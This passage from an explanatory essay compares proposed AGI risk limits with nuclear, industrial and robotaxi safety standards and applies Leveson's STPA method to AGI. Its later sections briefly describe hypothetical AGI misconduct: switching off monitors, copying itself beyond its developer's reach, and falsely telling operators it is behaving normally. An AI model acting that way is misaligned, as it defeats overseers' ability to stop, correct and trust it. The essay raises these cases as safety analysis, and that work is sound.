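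He also thinks that ordinary engineers don't treat safety as infinitely more important than everything else, and that nobody will be able to prove much about an AGI. He thinks demanding certainty would direct research towards proofs that nobody will find.

Soares's definition also requires the AGI to be powerful enough to matter. People can already build AI systems that won't destroy the world, so a safe but useless system could meet a limit on risk alone. He wants an AGI that could end the period in which anyone might build a deadly one.

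The drawback of this condition is that an AGI that can stop everyone else from building AGI can also do enormous harm. A developer who wants help with cancer research doesn't need a system that powerful, and a less capable one would probably be less dangerous. It would be better to let developers state what their system is for, as Guide 51 requires, and then limit the risk of a system that can do that job.

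### Whether reaching 50% makes the rest easy

Soares does not want developers to stop at 50%. He thinks that anyone who got that far with a powerful AGI would have solved most of the problem and could easily lower the risk much further. He compares this to finding a circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time, which an engineer can run repeatedly to take the majority answer. About 24,000 runs reduce the chance of a wrong majority to 1 in 1,000, and about 79,000 to 1 in 100 million. Each further tenfold reduction takes only about 11,000 more runs.

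The circuit can easily improve this probability because its errors are independent and a wrong answer does no damage. An AGI meets neither condition. Much of its 50% would come from doubt about whether the developer's control method works at all, and a method that doesn't work may fail in every copy of the system.

Experience with other technologies suggests that the first tenfold reduction in risk can be easy and later ones hard. In the software experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, six fixes removed nearly all the failures, but the last bug would have taken impossibly long to find. NASA lost two space shuttles in 135 flights, a rate of about 1.5%, which is far below 50% but still thousands of times above one in a million. Airliners have fewer than one fatal crash per million flights, but the industry reached that rate by learning from decades of crashes. Checking also gets harder,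 because by the 3/n rule, showing that a risk is ten times lower takes ten times as much testing without a failure.

Yudkowsky has claimed, more modestly, that a developer who could avoid near-certain disaster could probably get the risk below 5% with slightly more effort. He may be right, but that implies little about whether anyone could reach Russell's limit of one in 100 million, since a 5% risk is five million times as high.

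### Russell's comparison with reactors and asteroids

One of Russell's two reasons for his proposed limit is a comparison with nuclear power. In a December 2025 interview with Whitworth, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he argued that if people accept a one in 10 million chance of a meltdown each year, they should accept only a one in 100 million to one in a billion chance of extinction.

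In testimony the same month for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's Sam Altman, Russell instead based his limit on natural risks. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said the risk from AGI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar threats, and that people would accept something closer to "1 in 100 million per year".

The argument from meltdowns is imprecise. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* reports that Russell, at a conference in Munich in January 2026, used one in a million a year for a meltdown, which is ten times higher than one in 10 million. American regulators have long used a higher benchmark still, 1 in 10,000 a year, for serious damage to a reactor's core. Extinction is also much more than ten or a hundred times worse than a meltdown. If a meltdown killed 8,000 people, extinction would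 kill a million times as many, and a proportionate limit would be one in 10 trillion.

The comparison with asteroids is more convincing. It implies that building AGI should at most roughly double a risk that people already live with. But the existence of an unavoidable risk doesn't automatically justify adding an avoidable one of the same size.

### Per deployment and per year

Soares's limit applies to each deployment and Russell's to each year. Over a century, Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year adds up to about one in a million. An AGI that ran for a century and barely met Soares's limit would therefore be about 500,000 times as dangerous as one that barely met Russell's.

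A limit on the risk of each deployment doesn't restrict how many AGIs people deploy. If ten developers each deployed an AGI with an independent 50% chance of killing over a billion people, the chance of avoiding such a disaster would be less than 1 in 1,000. Soares's limit works only if the first deployment makes the others unnecessary or impossible.

Whoever sets a yearly limit has to decide whether it applies to each AGI or to all of them together. Russell's comparison suggests a shared limit, because the asteroid risk is a total for the whole planet. If a hundred AGIs split that limit equally, each would be allowed a yearly risk of one in 10 billion. The limit should also apply to each year separately, because an AGI might be most dangerous in its first weeks, and a developer shouldn't be able to average that risk over many safer years afterwards.

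### How safe is safe enough?

In 1969, the American engineer Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, tried to work out how much risk society accepts in return for a technology's benefits. This question is now usually put as "How safe is safe enough?" Starr studied the risks people already took and found that they accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as they do when others impose the risk on them. A company that switched on an AGI would impose the risk on almost everybody.

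Khlaaf and West quote Starr's later recommendation for nuclear power, which proposed an upper limit of about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per person per year and a design target of 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million. (The same passage also gives the target as 0.1 deaths per million people, which would be 10⁻⁷.) 10⁻⁸ happens to be the higher of Russell's two figures, but Starr was limiting individual risk, which is one person's chance of dying in a year, rather than societal risk, which is the chance of a single event that kills many people.

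The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals, adopted in 1986, are also mainly about the risk to individuals. For people living near a nuclear plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying suddenly in an accident, and the plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. Americans then had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of accidental death each year, so the first goal allows an added risk of about 1 in 2 million a year.

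Britain's national safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, set out two main levels for a person's yearly risk of death in its 2001 guidance, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. A risk of up to 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable", and an activity may impose a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 on a member of the public. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Britain's nuclear regulator uses the same two figures.

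Each person's risk of dying in an extinction caused by AGI equals the probability of that extinction. An AGI could therefore meet a limit on individual risk while exposing all 8 billion people to the same disaster. The table treats each yearly limit as a limit on the probability of extinction and multiplies it by 8 billion to get the average number of deaths per year. The last row extends a British criterion for large accidents.

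| Yearly limit | Chance of extinction | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| British maximum for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| British “broadly acceptable” level | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| US nuclear goal for accidental deaths | 1 in 2 million | 4,000 |
| Russell's higher figure | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| Russell's lower figure | 1 in a billion | 8 |
| British criterion for large accidents, extended | about 1 in a trillion | about 0.01 |

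At Soares's limit, the average would be at least 500 million deaths per deployment, and 4 billion if the disaster killed everyone.

About eighty people die on the world's roads every 35 minutes, so an average of eighty deaths a year is small by comparison, but the average doesn't reflect how the deaths would happen. Road deaths happen separately, and the survivors can make the roads safer, whereas an AGI at Russell's higher figure would kill nobody in almost every year and then, perhaps, everybody at once.

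### Extending Britain's limit for large accidents

HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people. At a single major industrial site, it considers the risk intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Extinction would kill 160 million times as many people. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for extinction is

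1/5,000 × 50/8,000,000,000 = 1/800,000,000,000

or about 1 in 10¹² per year. This is around 8,000 times stricter than Russell's higher figure.

There is good reason to doubt the result, because HSE's criterion is weak support for a claim about the whole human species. HSE based it on oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Ministers had judged the risk from these installations only just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and might not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

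The limit also depends on making the permitted frequency inversely proportional to the number of deaths. If the frequency had to fall with the square of the number of deaths, to reflect a special aversion to huge disasters, the limit would be about 1 in 10²⁰. The record of industrial accidents cannot determine which rule to use for 8 billion deaths.

HSE itself did not judge societal risk by numbers alone. Its policy in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, was not to force companies to reduce purely societal risks. But in its 2001 guidance, HSE stated that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood". Someone who puts extinction in that category would reject every row of the table.

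The calculation does show that individual limits are too lenient for extinction. A regulator who applied the "broadly acceptable" level to an AGI would allow a risk more than 800,000 times as high as the extended criterion allows. Even if the extension is too strict by a factor of 1,000, the individual limit is more than 800 times too high by the standard Britain applies to a chemical plant.

### What people at AI companies estimate

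In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. The Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* also lists estimates of up to 20% from Elon Musk, who founded xAI, and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. Dario Amodei sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Whitworth also reports an estimate of 10% from Sundar Pichai, the head of Google.

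Hubinger's 10% is about 1% a year if spread evenly over ten years. That is a million times Russell's higher limit, and an average of about 80 million deaths a year. Russell told Whitworth that AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. In Munich he said ten million times, which he got by dividing a one in ten chance, with no stated period, by a limit of one in 100 million. Such a comparison can easily be off by a factor of ten when one of the numbers has no time period.

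All of these estimates are below 50%. If they described a single deployment of a powerful AGI, they would probably satisfy Soares's definition, but they would far exceed Russell's limit. Soares, however, thinks the real chance of disaster is much higher than these estimates.

The estimates are judgements, not measurements. "Doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control, and most people who estimate its probability are forecasting politics and regulation as well as technology. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Hinton calls such numbers "a wild guess". The same article gives Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

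Corporate marketing does not explain the high estimates of extinction risk. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. Over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power at 10% or more.

### The cost of waiting

A strict limit could delay AGI for a long time, and people may die because of the delay too. Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* that Russell has accused governments of letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligent system could cure diseases and reverse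 ageing.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left to live on average. With it, they would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, which gives about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

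which is true for any x below about 97%. The answer depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33%.

In total years of life, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years, and hardly anyone would agree to that. The model behind the 97% also leaves out the option of waiting until the launch is safer. When Bostrom adds that option later in the paper, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow. For many parameter settings, he recommends reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

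About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. If an AGI would prevent all of those deaths from its first day, waiting a year to launch it would save lives on average only if the wait lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. A year of research that cut the risk from 10% to 8% would easily justify the delay. Cutting it from one in a million to one in 100 million would not, because that would save about 8,000 lives on average, while 62 million people would die during the year.

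On these assumptions, Russell's limit is much too strict. But the assumptions are very favourable to AGI, since no technology stops all deaths at once. They also count only people alive today. Bostrom acknowledges that even very long delays can be worthwhile for someone who gives weight to future generations, as he argued in 2003. In an online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that choosing the best timeline would require considering important factors that the paper doesn't cover.

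The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A patient agrees to an operation, but a company that launched an AGI would be deciding for 8 billion people, including healthy 20-year-olds who would lose little by waiting. The mathematician Olle Häggström makes this objection in *Full speed ahead!* and asks that a solid majority of the world's population agree to the launch. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster for the prospect of living to 1,000.

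Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, likewise argues that a small group should not gamble with the future of civilisation. He is criticising utilitarians at AI companies, who he fears might risk human extinction to create a universe full of happy AIs, and is not responding directly to Bostrom's paper. That criticism doesn't apply to Bostrom's calculation, which counts only living people. But Hendrycks's objection to a small group taking the gamble still applies, and a better estimate of life expectancy would not answer it.

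Starr similarly held, according to Khlaaf and West, that technical experts in a democracy estimate the risk and leave others to decide whether to accept it. Soares and Russell are both technical experts proposing a limit, though Russell wants governments to set it. At an AI summit in India, he urged them to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", NDTV reported.

### Evidence that an AGI meets a limit

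Soares's limit is so high that a few harmless deployments could support the claim that a kind of AGI meets it. If each AGI of that kind had a 50% chance of killing over a billion people, five deployments in a row would avoid such a disaster only about 3% of the time. Five harmless deployments would therefore suggest, with about 97% confidence, that the risk was below 50%. This assumes that the five were alike and independent, and the first AGI would have to be deployed without this evidence.

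Before that first deployment, a developer would have to rely on tests of weaker systems, inspection of the model and its controls, and a theory of why the AGI won't attack people. Good evidence of this kind might persuade most experts that the risk was below 50%. Experts' current forecasts differ too widely to show whether the risk is below that level.

Testing could not show that an AGI meets Russell's limit, because it would take about 300 million years without an extinction. If a theoretical argument were used instead, and the yearly risk would be 1% if that argument were wrong, the chance of its being wrong would have to be below one in a million. Ord and colleagues considered even a 1 in 1,000 chance of error optimistic for many scientific arguments. The extended British limit would be even harder to demonstrate. Physicists reached a similar figure for colliders only because similar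 collisions had already happened many times in nature.

It is much easier to show that an AGI fails Russell's limit than to show that it meets it. Suppose a regulator thinks there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that Hubinger is right about a yearly risk of 1%, and otherwise no risk. The overall risk is still 1 in 100,000 a year, 1,000 times the limit. A developer would have to refute the pessimists almost completely, and optimism from most experts would not be enough.

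A safety goal based on Russell's limit could read: "In every year, the total probability that AGI systems cause human extinction is below one in 100 million, a level that governments have set on behalf of the people at risk." This would in effect ban AGIs built with current methods. Russell would probably welcome that, since he signed a public letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until developers can build it safely. He told Whitworth he thinks they eventually can, by a "long, narrow, difficult" path that the industry isn't following.

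## Robotaxis and the limits of an average-risk standard

Robotaxi companies already run machines that make their own decisions in public and can kill people. They usually defend their cars by comparing them with human drivers, but a fleet can do well on that comparison and still behave in ways nobody should accept.

### Three standards for road vehicles

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares three car-industry standards. All three define safety as acceptable risk, as Guide 51 does, but they cover different causes of harm. The industry calls a risk "unreasonable" if it is unacceptable by society's moral standards.

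| Standard | Definition of safety | Causes of harm covered |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | absence of unreasonable risk | malfunctions |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | the same | gaps in the specification and limits of the technology |
| UL 4600 (2023) | acceptable risk, as defined in the safety case | any, for the vehicle as a whole |

Suppose a driverless car hits a road worker. If its brakes failed, the accident falls under ISO 26262. But perhaps everything worked as designed, and the software didn't recognise the worker because its training data included too few people in yellow clothing. ISO 21448 covers this second case, which ISO 26262 largely misses because it is based on the assumption that a car built exactly as intended will be safe.

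Companies that follow ISO 26262 usually check each hazard separately, so a car could pass every check and still be too dangerous overall. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks. It also counts damage to property and the environment, whereas ISO 26262 counts only injury to people. The weakness of UL 4600 is that whoever writes the safety case also defines "acceptable", so a company could choose a lax limit and then make a sound argument that its car meets it.

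### Safer than the average driver

The companies' favourite comparison is a positive risk balance, meaning that automated cars put people at lower risk on the road than average human drivers do. A German government ethics commission proposed it in 2017 along with other conditions, which the industry tends not to mention. One was a ban on using personal characteristics to choose the victim of an unavoidable crash.

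United Nations and European Union rules for automated vehicles also use human driving as a baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025). The review notes that it is unclear how to deal with anything beyond net accident statistics.

The average driver is also not a very demanding standard. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) reports that alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States. A robotaxi with 10% fewer fatal crashes than average would have a positive risk balance, but a passenger might well be safer with a sober human driver.

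### Before release and after it

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. There were then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

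Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers is harder. If they really had 20% fewer deaths, they would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years, to have a good chance of proving it. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet could show that it matches the human injury rate with only 3.9 million injury-free miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish safety by test-driving alone, and recommended pilot projects and regulations designed to change as evidence came in.

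Companies therefore released their cars based on other evidence. Waymo, the largest American operator, writes a safety case and relies partly on simulation. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with a simulated Waymo car. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about mistakes people make, but it can't reveal mistakes that only a robotaxi would make.

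By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes that injured someone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death (about 3, against an expected 58).

Waymo still doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's report, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so even zero deaths would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. If robotaxis cause 80% fewer deaths, a fleet would probably need to drive around 580 million miles to confirm it.

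The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, published its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

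This is strong evidence for Waymo, but not for robotaxis in general. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. The study, *Rise of the machines*, limits its results to the vehicles it examined and warns that reading crash reports one by one will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

The evidence also applies only to certain conditions. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on an engineers' mailing list, Strigini pointed out that Kalra and Paddock's inference assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways and covers cities with little snow, so it provides little evidence about driving in a blizzard in Denver, where the company was preparing to launch in July 2026. It also combines many versions of the software, so the good record of older versions could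 make a bad new one hard to detect.

### Behaviour that a good average can hide

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her. It stopped, lost track of her and then pulled over, dragging her underneath it. Any competent driver would find out where the injured person was before moving the car, even though pulling over is usually sensible after a crash.

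Two months earlier, another Cruise car had entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine, injuring the robotaxi's passenger. The fire engine was crossing on red with its lights and siren on, and the rules of the road required the robotaxi to give way.

San Francisco's emergency services also reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later raised the count to 74. In such incidents, a car often stops because its software can't determine how to proceed safely. Stopping lowers the car's own crash risk but may delay an ambulance. Koopman and Widen note that nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents injured someone.

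Comparing crash rates mostly misses this kind of harm. Waymo counts a crash only if something touches its car. If a patient died because a stationary robotaxi had blocked an ambulance, the death would not appear in the figures.

A rare but terrible mistake also barely changes an average. If a Waymo car had dragged someone and seriously injured them, the company's total would have risen from about 3 serious crashes to 4, and its 95% reduction would have become 93%. The fleet would still look excellent even though it had a fault that needed fixing.

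Koopman and Widen are also concerned about who gets hurt. They imagine robotaxis that halve road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. In a city with 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians, this would mean 50 deaths, 40 of them pedestrians. The average risk would halve, but people on foot, many of whom never chose to ride in a robotaxi, would be in twice as much danger.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has historically judged particular defects and patterns of accidents rather than a vehicle's overall balance of risk. One recall covered software that let cars roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Even if a study found rolling stops safer overall because they prevented rear-end collisions, Koopman and Widen think people would still object to a company that programmed its cars to break the law.

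Smart Cities Dive quotes Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety officials, arguing that people should judge robotaxis by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video" or an isolated incident. He is right that one accident is a poor reason to ban a fleet that prevents hundreds of injuries. But a regulator can let the fleet keep running and still require the company to correct the behaviour involved.

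### Koopman and Widen's definitions

Koopman and Widen want to replace the industry's definitions with new ones. The main changes are these:

- A system is **acceptable** if a safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints. They advise against using the word "safe" alone.
- A **safety constraint** is "a limitation imposed on risk or other aspects of the system" by the requirements of stakeholders, including people outside the company.
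- A **loss** is any adverse outcome, including harm to society such as a blocked emergency route.
- **Risk** combines the probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, with how much the consequences matter to stakeholders.

Their "safety constraint" is broader than the one in system-safety theory because it includes limits on risk, such as an absence of unreasonable risk, a positive risk balance, and a cap on the danger to pedestrians.

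Other requirements are constraints in the narrower sense, because they govern what the car does. It must stop completely at stop signs and respond safely in conditions it was not designed for. It must also leave the traffic lane when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, even if the software calculates that a collision is unlikely. Under a limit on total risk, a company can offset an increase in one danger by reducing another, but under these requirements it can't make up for ignoring fire engines by driving better elsewhere.

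Koopman and Widen accept that some of these constraints might reduce overall safety. If rolling stops did save lives, for example, banning them would lead to more deaths. It would be better for legislators to change the rule after seeing the evidence than for companies to exempt themselves, because companies would be tempted to do so for convenience. It is harder to decide which stakeholders may impose constraints and what to do when their demands conflict. Koopman and Widen don't settle this, and they present their definitions as the start of a discussion.

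### Why extinction is different

A robotaxi company can confirm that its cars are safe after releasing them because people are still alive to count the failures. Within weeks of the dragging accident, California suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars, and other companies could learn from what went wrong. Waymo cites a RAND study that found that releasing cars only slightly better than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. That argument depends on being able to correct the cars later, and nobody could correct an AGI after it caused human extinction.

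Smaller accidents are also better evidence about the risk of fatal ones on the road than they would be about the risk of catastrophe from an AGI. Because there are about 70 reported road injuries for every death, a large fall in injuries is a good sign that deaths are falling too, before anyone can measure deaths directly. Nobody knows the equivalent ratio for an AGI. A catastrophe might follow thousands of failed attempts to disable a monitor, or none.

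A positive risk balance also needs a baseline. IIHS could compare Waymo with 222 billion miles of human driving. Soares's 50% limit amounts to a positive risk balance for extinction, since he compares a careful developer's AGI with the danger from AGI built by everyone else. But that danger has to be forecast, and a developer who exaggerates it can make almost any AGI look like an improvement.

### What AGI developers could borrow

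The robotaxi cases support combining a risk limit with rules about behaviour. For an AGI, such a standard might read: "The probability that this AGI causes human extinction is below the accepted level. It never does anything on a published list of forbidden acts, even if the act seems harmless at the time. It operates only under conditions in which its developer has tested it."

The acts forbidden to an AGI might include switching off a monitor, copying itself to an unapproved computer and giving its operators false information. An AGI that switched off its monitor to finish a job faster would break the rule even if no harm followed, just as a car breaks the law by rolling through a stop sign at an empty junction.

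The tested conditions would specify the AGI's software version, its tools, its permissions and how many copies may run at once. Giving it internet access for the first time would require new tests, just as sending a robotaxi from Phoenix into the snow would. Without a driver, a robotaxi has to detect when it has left the conditions it was designed for, and Koopman and Widen warn that machine-learning systems are bad at recognising what their training left out. An AGI's developer should therefore use separate equipment to block untested tools, instead of relying on the AGI to refuse them. Blocking tools would not prevent every untested situation, because a system that can do almost any intellectual work will constantly meet new problems even with familiar tools.

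Developers also need to test whether a system can stop safely. A group of robotaxis became stranded in San Francisco, reportedly because a concert elsewhere had overloaded the mobile network. If hospitals or power companies came to depend on an AGI, an emergency shutdown could hurt people, and operators who knew this might hesitate to order one. The developer would need a fallback that keeps those services running.

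Before deployment, a developer could demonstrate the fallback, show that the equipment blocks untested tools, and report how often the AGI attempted forbidden acts in trials. This evidence would not make the limit on extinction risk any easier to verify.

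## Safety as enforced constraints: Leveson's system-safety theory

A rule that makes a robotaxi give way to fire engines limits what the car does, however low its average crash rate is. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology bases her theory of safety on such limits. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she defines safety as the absence of accidents, and an accident as an unplanned event that causes an unacceptable loss. She holds that engineers achieve safety by enforcing constraints on how a system behaves, and that making its parts more reliable is often not enough.

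### An outcome-based definition with a constraint-based method

A system's stakeholders decide which losses are unacceptable. Deaths and injuries usually come first, but the list can also include pollution, a failed mission or lost data. For a spacecraft that would explore an icy moon, the losses included a later mission possibly mistaking microbes from Earth for native life.

In *Safety-III*, a later paper, Leveson words the definition as "freedom from unacceptable losses as identified by the system stakeholders". The 1999 edition of Guide 51 has similar wording, but with "risk" where Leveson has "losses". A kettle that scalds a child may still have been safe under Guide 51, because the risk may have been tolerable, but it was not safe under Leveson's definition if scalding was on the list of losses.

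Leveson's definition is therefore outcome-based, and it has the same drawback as Ellen's, since nobody can check in advance that an AGI will never cause a listed loss. People can check much of her constraint-based method in advance, but enforcing every constraint does not prove that the AGI is safe by her definition, because the constraints may be incomplete.

Leveson also distinguishes safety from reliability, which is the probability that something does what its requirements specify. A gun is as reliable in a crowded shopping centre as in an empty desert, but firing it in the shopping centre may kill people. Greater reliability can even make something less safe. A stronger tank bursts less often, but it does more damage when it bursts because the pressure inside is higher. An AGI could be extremely dangerous because it very reliably does what its users ask.

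### A spacecraft lost without a broken part

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999. It was supposed to slow its descent with a parachute and then engines, which its software had to shut down as soon as the legs touched the ground. Sensors in the legs were meant to detect touchdown, but they also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. Investigators think the software treated this signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres up. The lander would have hit the ground at about 80 kilometres per hour.

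According to Leveson, no part failed. Engineers expected the false signal, and the software responded to a touchdown signal as required. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, add that the programmers had set this part of the software to start early to spread the load on the processor, so it was already running when the legs unfolded.

Other accounts put more of the blame on the software. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* says that engineers had not properly implemented the code for ignoring early touchdown signals. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's gives an explanation that fits both versions. The programmers were required to ignore false signals, but the requirements did not describe the ones that came from the unfolding legs, so the programmers did not account for them properly. The software may have met its requirements as the programmers understood them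 and still failed to do what the mission needed.

More reliable parts would not have saved the lander. Three identical computers taking a majority vote would not have saved it either, because all three would have received the same signal and voted to shut down the engines.

Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. It needs a goal, a way to act on the system, a way to observe it, and an accurate model of the system's state, and it has to act in time. The lander's computer could act and observe, but its model was wrong. In Thomas's (2024) account, the computer "believed" that the spacecraft was on the ground, so it gave a command that was unsafe in the air.

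### Hazard analysis in four steps

Leveson's method for finding such problems before an accident is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the handbook divides into four steps. Her simplest example is a machine with a dangerous high-power source under a cover. An automatic controller has to turn the power off when somebody opens the cover.

The analyst starts with losses and hazards. Here the loss is that the machine injures or kills someone, and the hazard is that a person is exposed to the power source. The constraint is therefore that the power must be off whenever the cover is not fully closed. If the constraint only required the power to be off when the cover is open, the controller could leave it on when it doesn't know where the cover is.

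Next, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. A person opens and closes the cover. A sensor reports the cover's position to the controller, which sends "on" and "off" commands to a switch. The drawing also includes the controller's model of whether the cover is closed and the power is on.

In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions by asking how each command could lead to the hazard.

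| What happens to the command | "Power off" | "Power on" |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | Power stays on after someone opens the cover | No danger |
| The controller gives it | No danger | Power comes on while the cover is open |
| It comes at the wrong time | Power goes off too late | Power comes on before the cover has fully closed |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply | Does not apply |

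The last row matters for continuous actions. For example, a pilot climbing to avoid another aircraft might level off too soon. Each danger in the table becomes a more precise constraint, such as a requirement that the power go off within a set number of milliseconds.

Finally, the analyst works out loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen. The power might stay on because the sensor missed the cover moving, the "off" command never reached the switch, or nobody told the programmers about the requirement. In the last case, every part would work as its makers intended.

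The best solution is to run the circuit through the cover, so that opening the cover breaks the circuit. If that is impractical, a warning light could show whether the power is off. The light should be on when the power is off, because bulbs burn out and a dead bulb would then make people more careful. Leveson advises analysts to check every such change for new hazards.

Analysts have also used STPA on much larger systems, including the US missile-defence system, where before its first deployment they found several previously unknown ways it might launch an interceptor by accident. Leveson describes a similar problem in a fictionalised version of the system. The software stops treating an object as a possible missile when any one of three conditions holds, and operators can switch off each condition. The designers had not considered what would happen if an operator switched off all three.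 The software would then keep treating old objects as possible missiles, and one mistaken command could enable firing with no missile in the sky.

Leveson and Thomas report that, in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more. They developed the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. Still, the older methods mostly look for broken parts, so they would probably have missed the operator who switched off all three conditions.

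### From human extinction to constraints

In an STPA analysis of an AGI, the loss could be human extinction, and the hazards should be states that the designers can prevent. Leveson points out that the designers of a chemical plant don't control the wind or where people live, so their hazard is the release of toxic chemicals, not the deaths of residents. Similarly, an AGI developer can't control how a new virus spreads, but it can control whether its AGI has access to a laboratory.

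A hazard should also not be a state the system needs to be in to do its job. Air traffic controllers try to keep aircraft from getting too close to each other, not from being in the air at the same time. "The AGI is running" would therefore be a poor choice of hazard, unless the analysis is meant to decide whether to build an AGI at all.

A developer might begin with these four hazards:

| Hazard | Constraint |
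|---|---|
| Nobody can stop every copy of the AGI | Authorised people must always be able to stop every copy |
| The AGI controls equipment that could kill billions of people | The AGI must never have access to such equipment |
| The AGI's abilities exceed what its safeguards can handle | The safeguards must always match or exceed its abilities |
| People can't survive without the AGI | Food, power and medical care must be able to continue without it |

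The first constraint does little good unless the fourth also holds. Constraints can also conflict. Leveson's example is a train whose doors must stay closed between stations but must open anywhere in an emergency. An AGI developer might want to limit who can stop the system, to prevent sabotage, but also want anyone who notices a disaster to be able to stop it.

The remaining steps show what the first constraint would require. The control structure would specify who may stop the AGI and how they would learn of trouble. Unsafe control actions could include failing to stop it, stopping it too late, or restarting it before anyone has found out what went wrong. In one loss scenario, the AGI tells the operators it is behaving normally and they believe it, so they act on a wrong model, as the lander's computer did.

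An accident can also happen when everybody does their job correctly but too slowly. Suppose an AGI needs ten minutes to copy itself beyond its developer's reach. If it takes four minutes to detect the attempt, five to decide what to do and two to shut the system down, the shutdown comes one minute too late. Making the off switch more reliable would not solve this problem, but deciding faster would.

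Focusing on hazards is useful because people can survive them. Two aircraft that get too close usually miss each other, and investigators can then find out what went wrong. If an AGI's operators lost control of it for an hour and then regained it, they could learn from that too. But Leveson warns that a long period without a loss often makes people overconfident, and that the changes they then make can increase the risk.

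### Two analyses of AI loss of control

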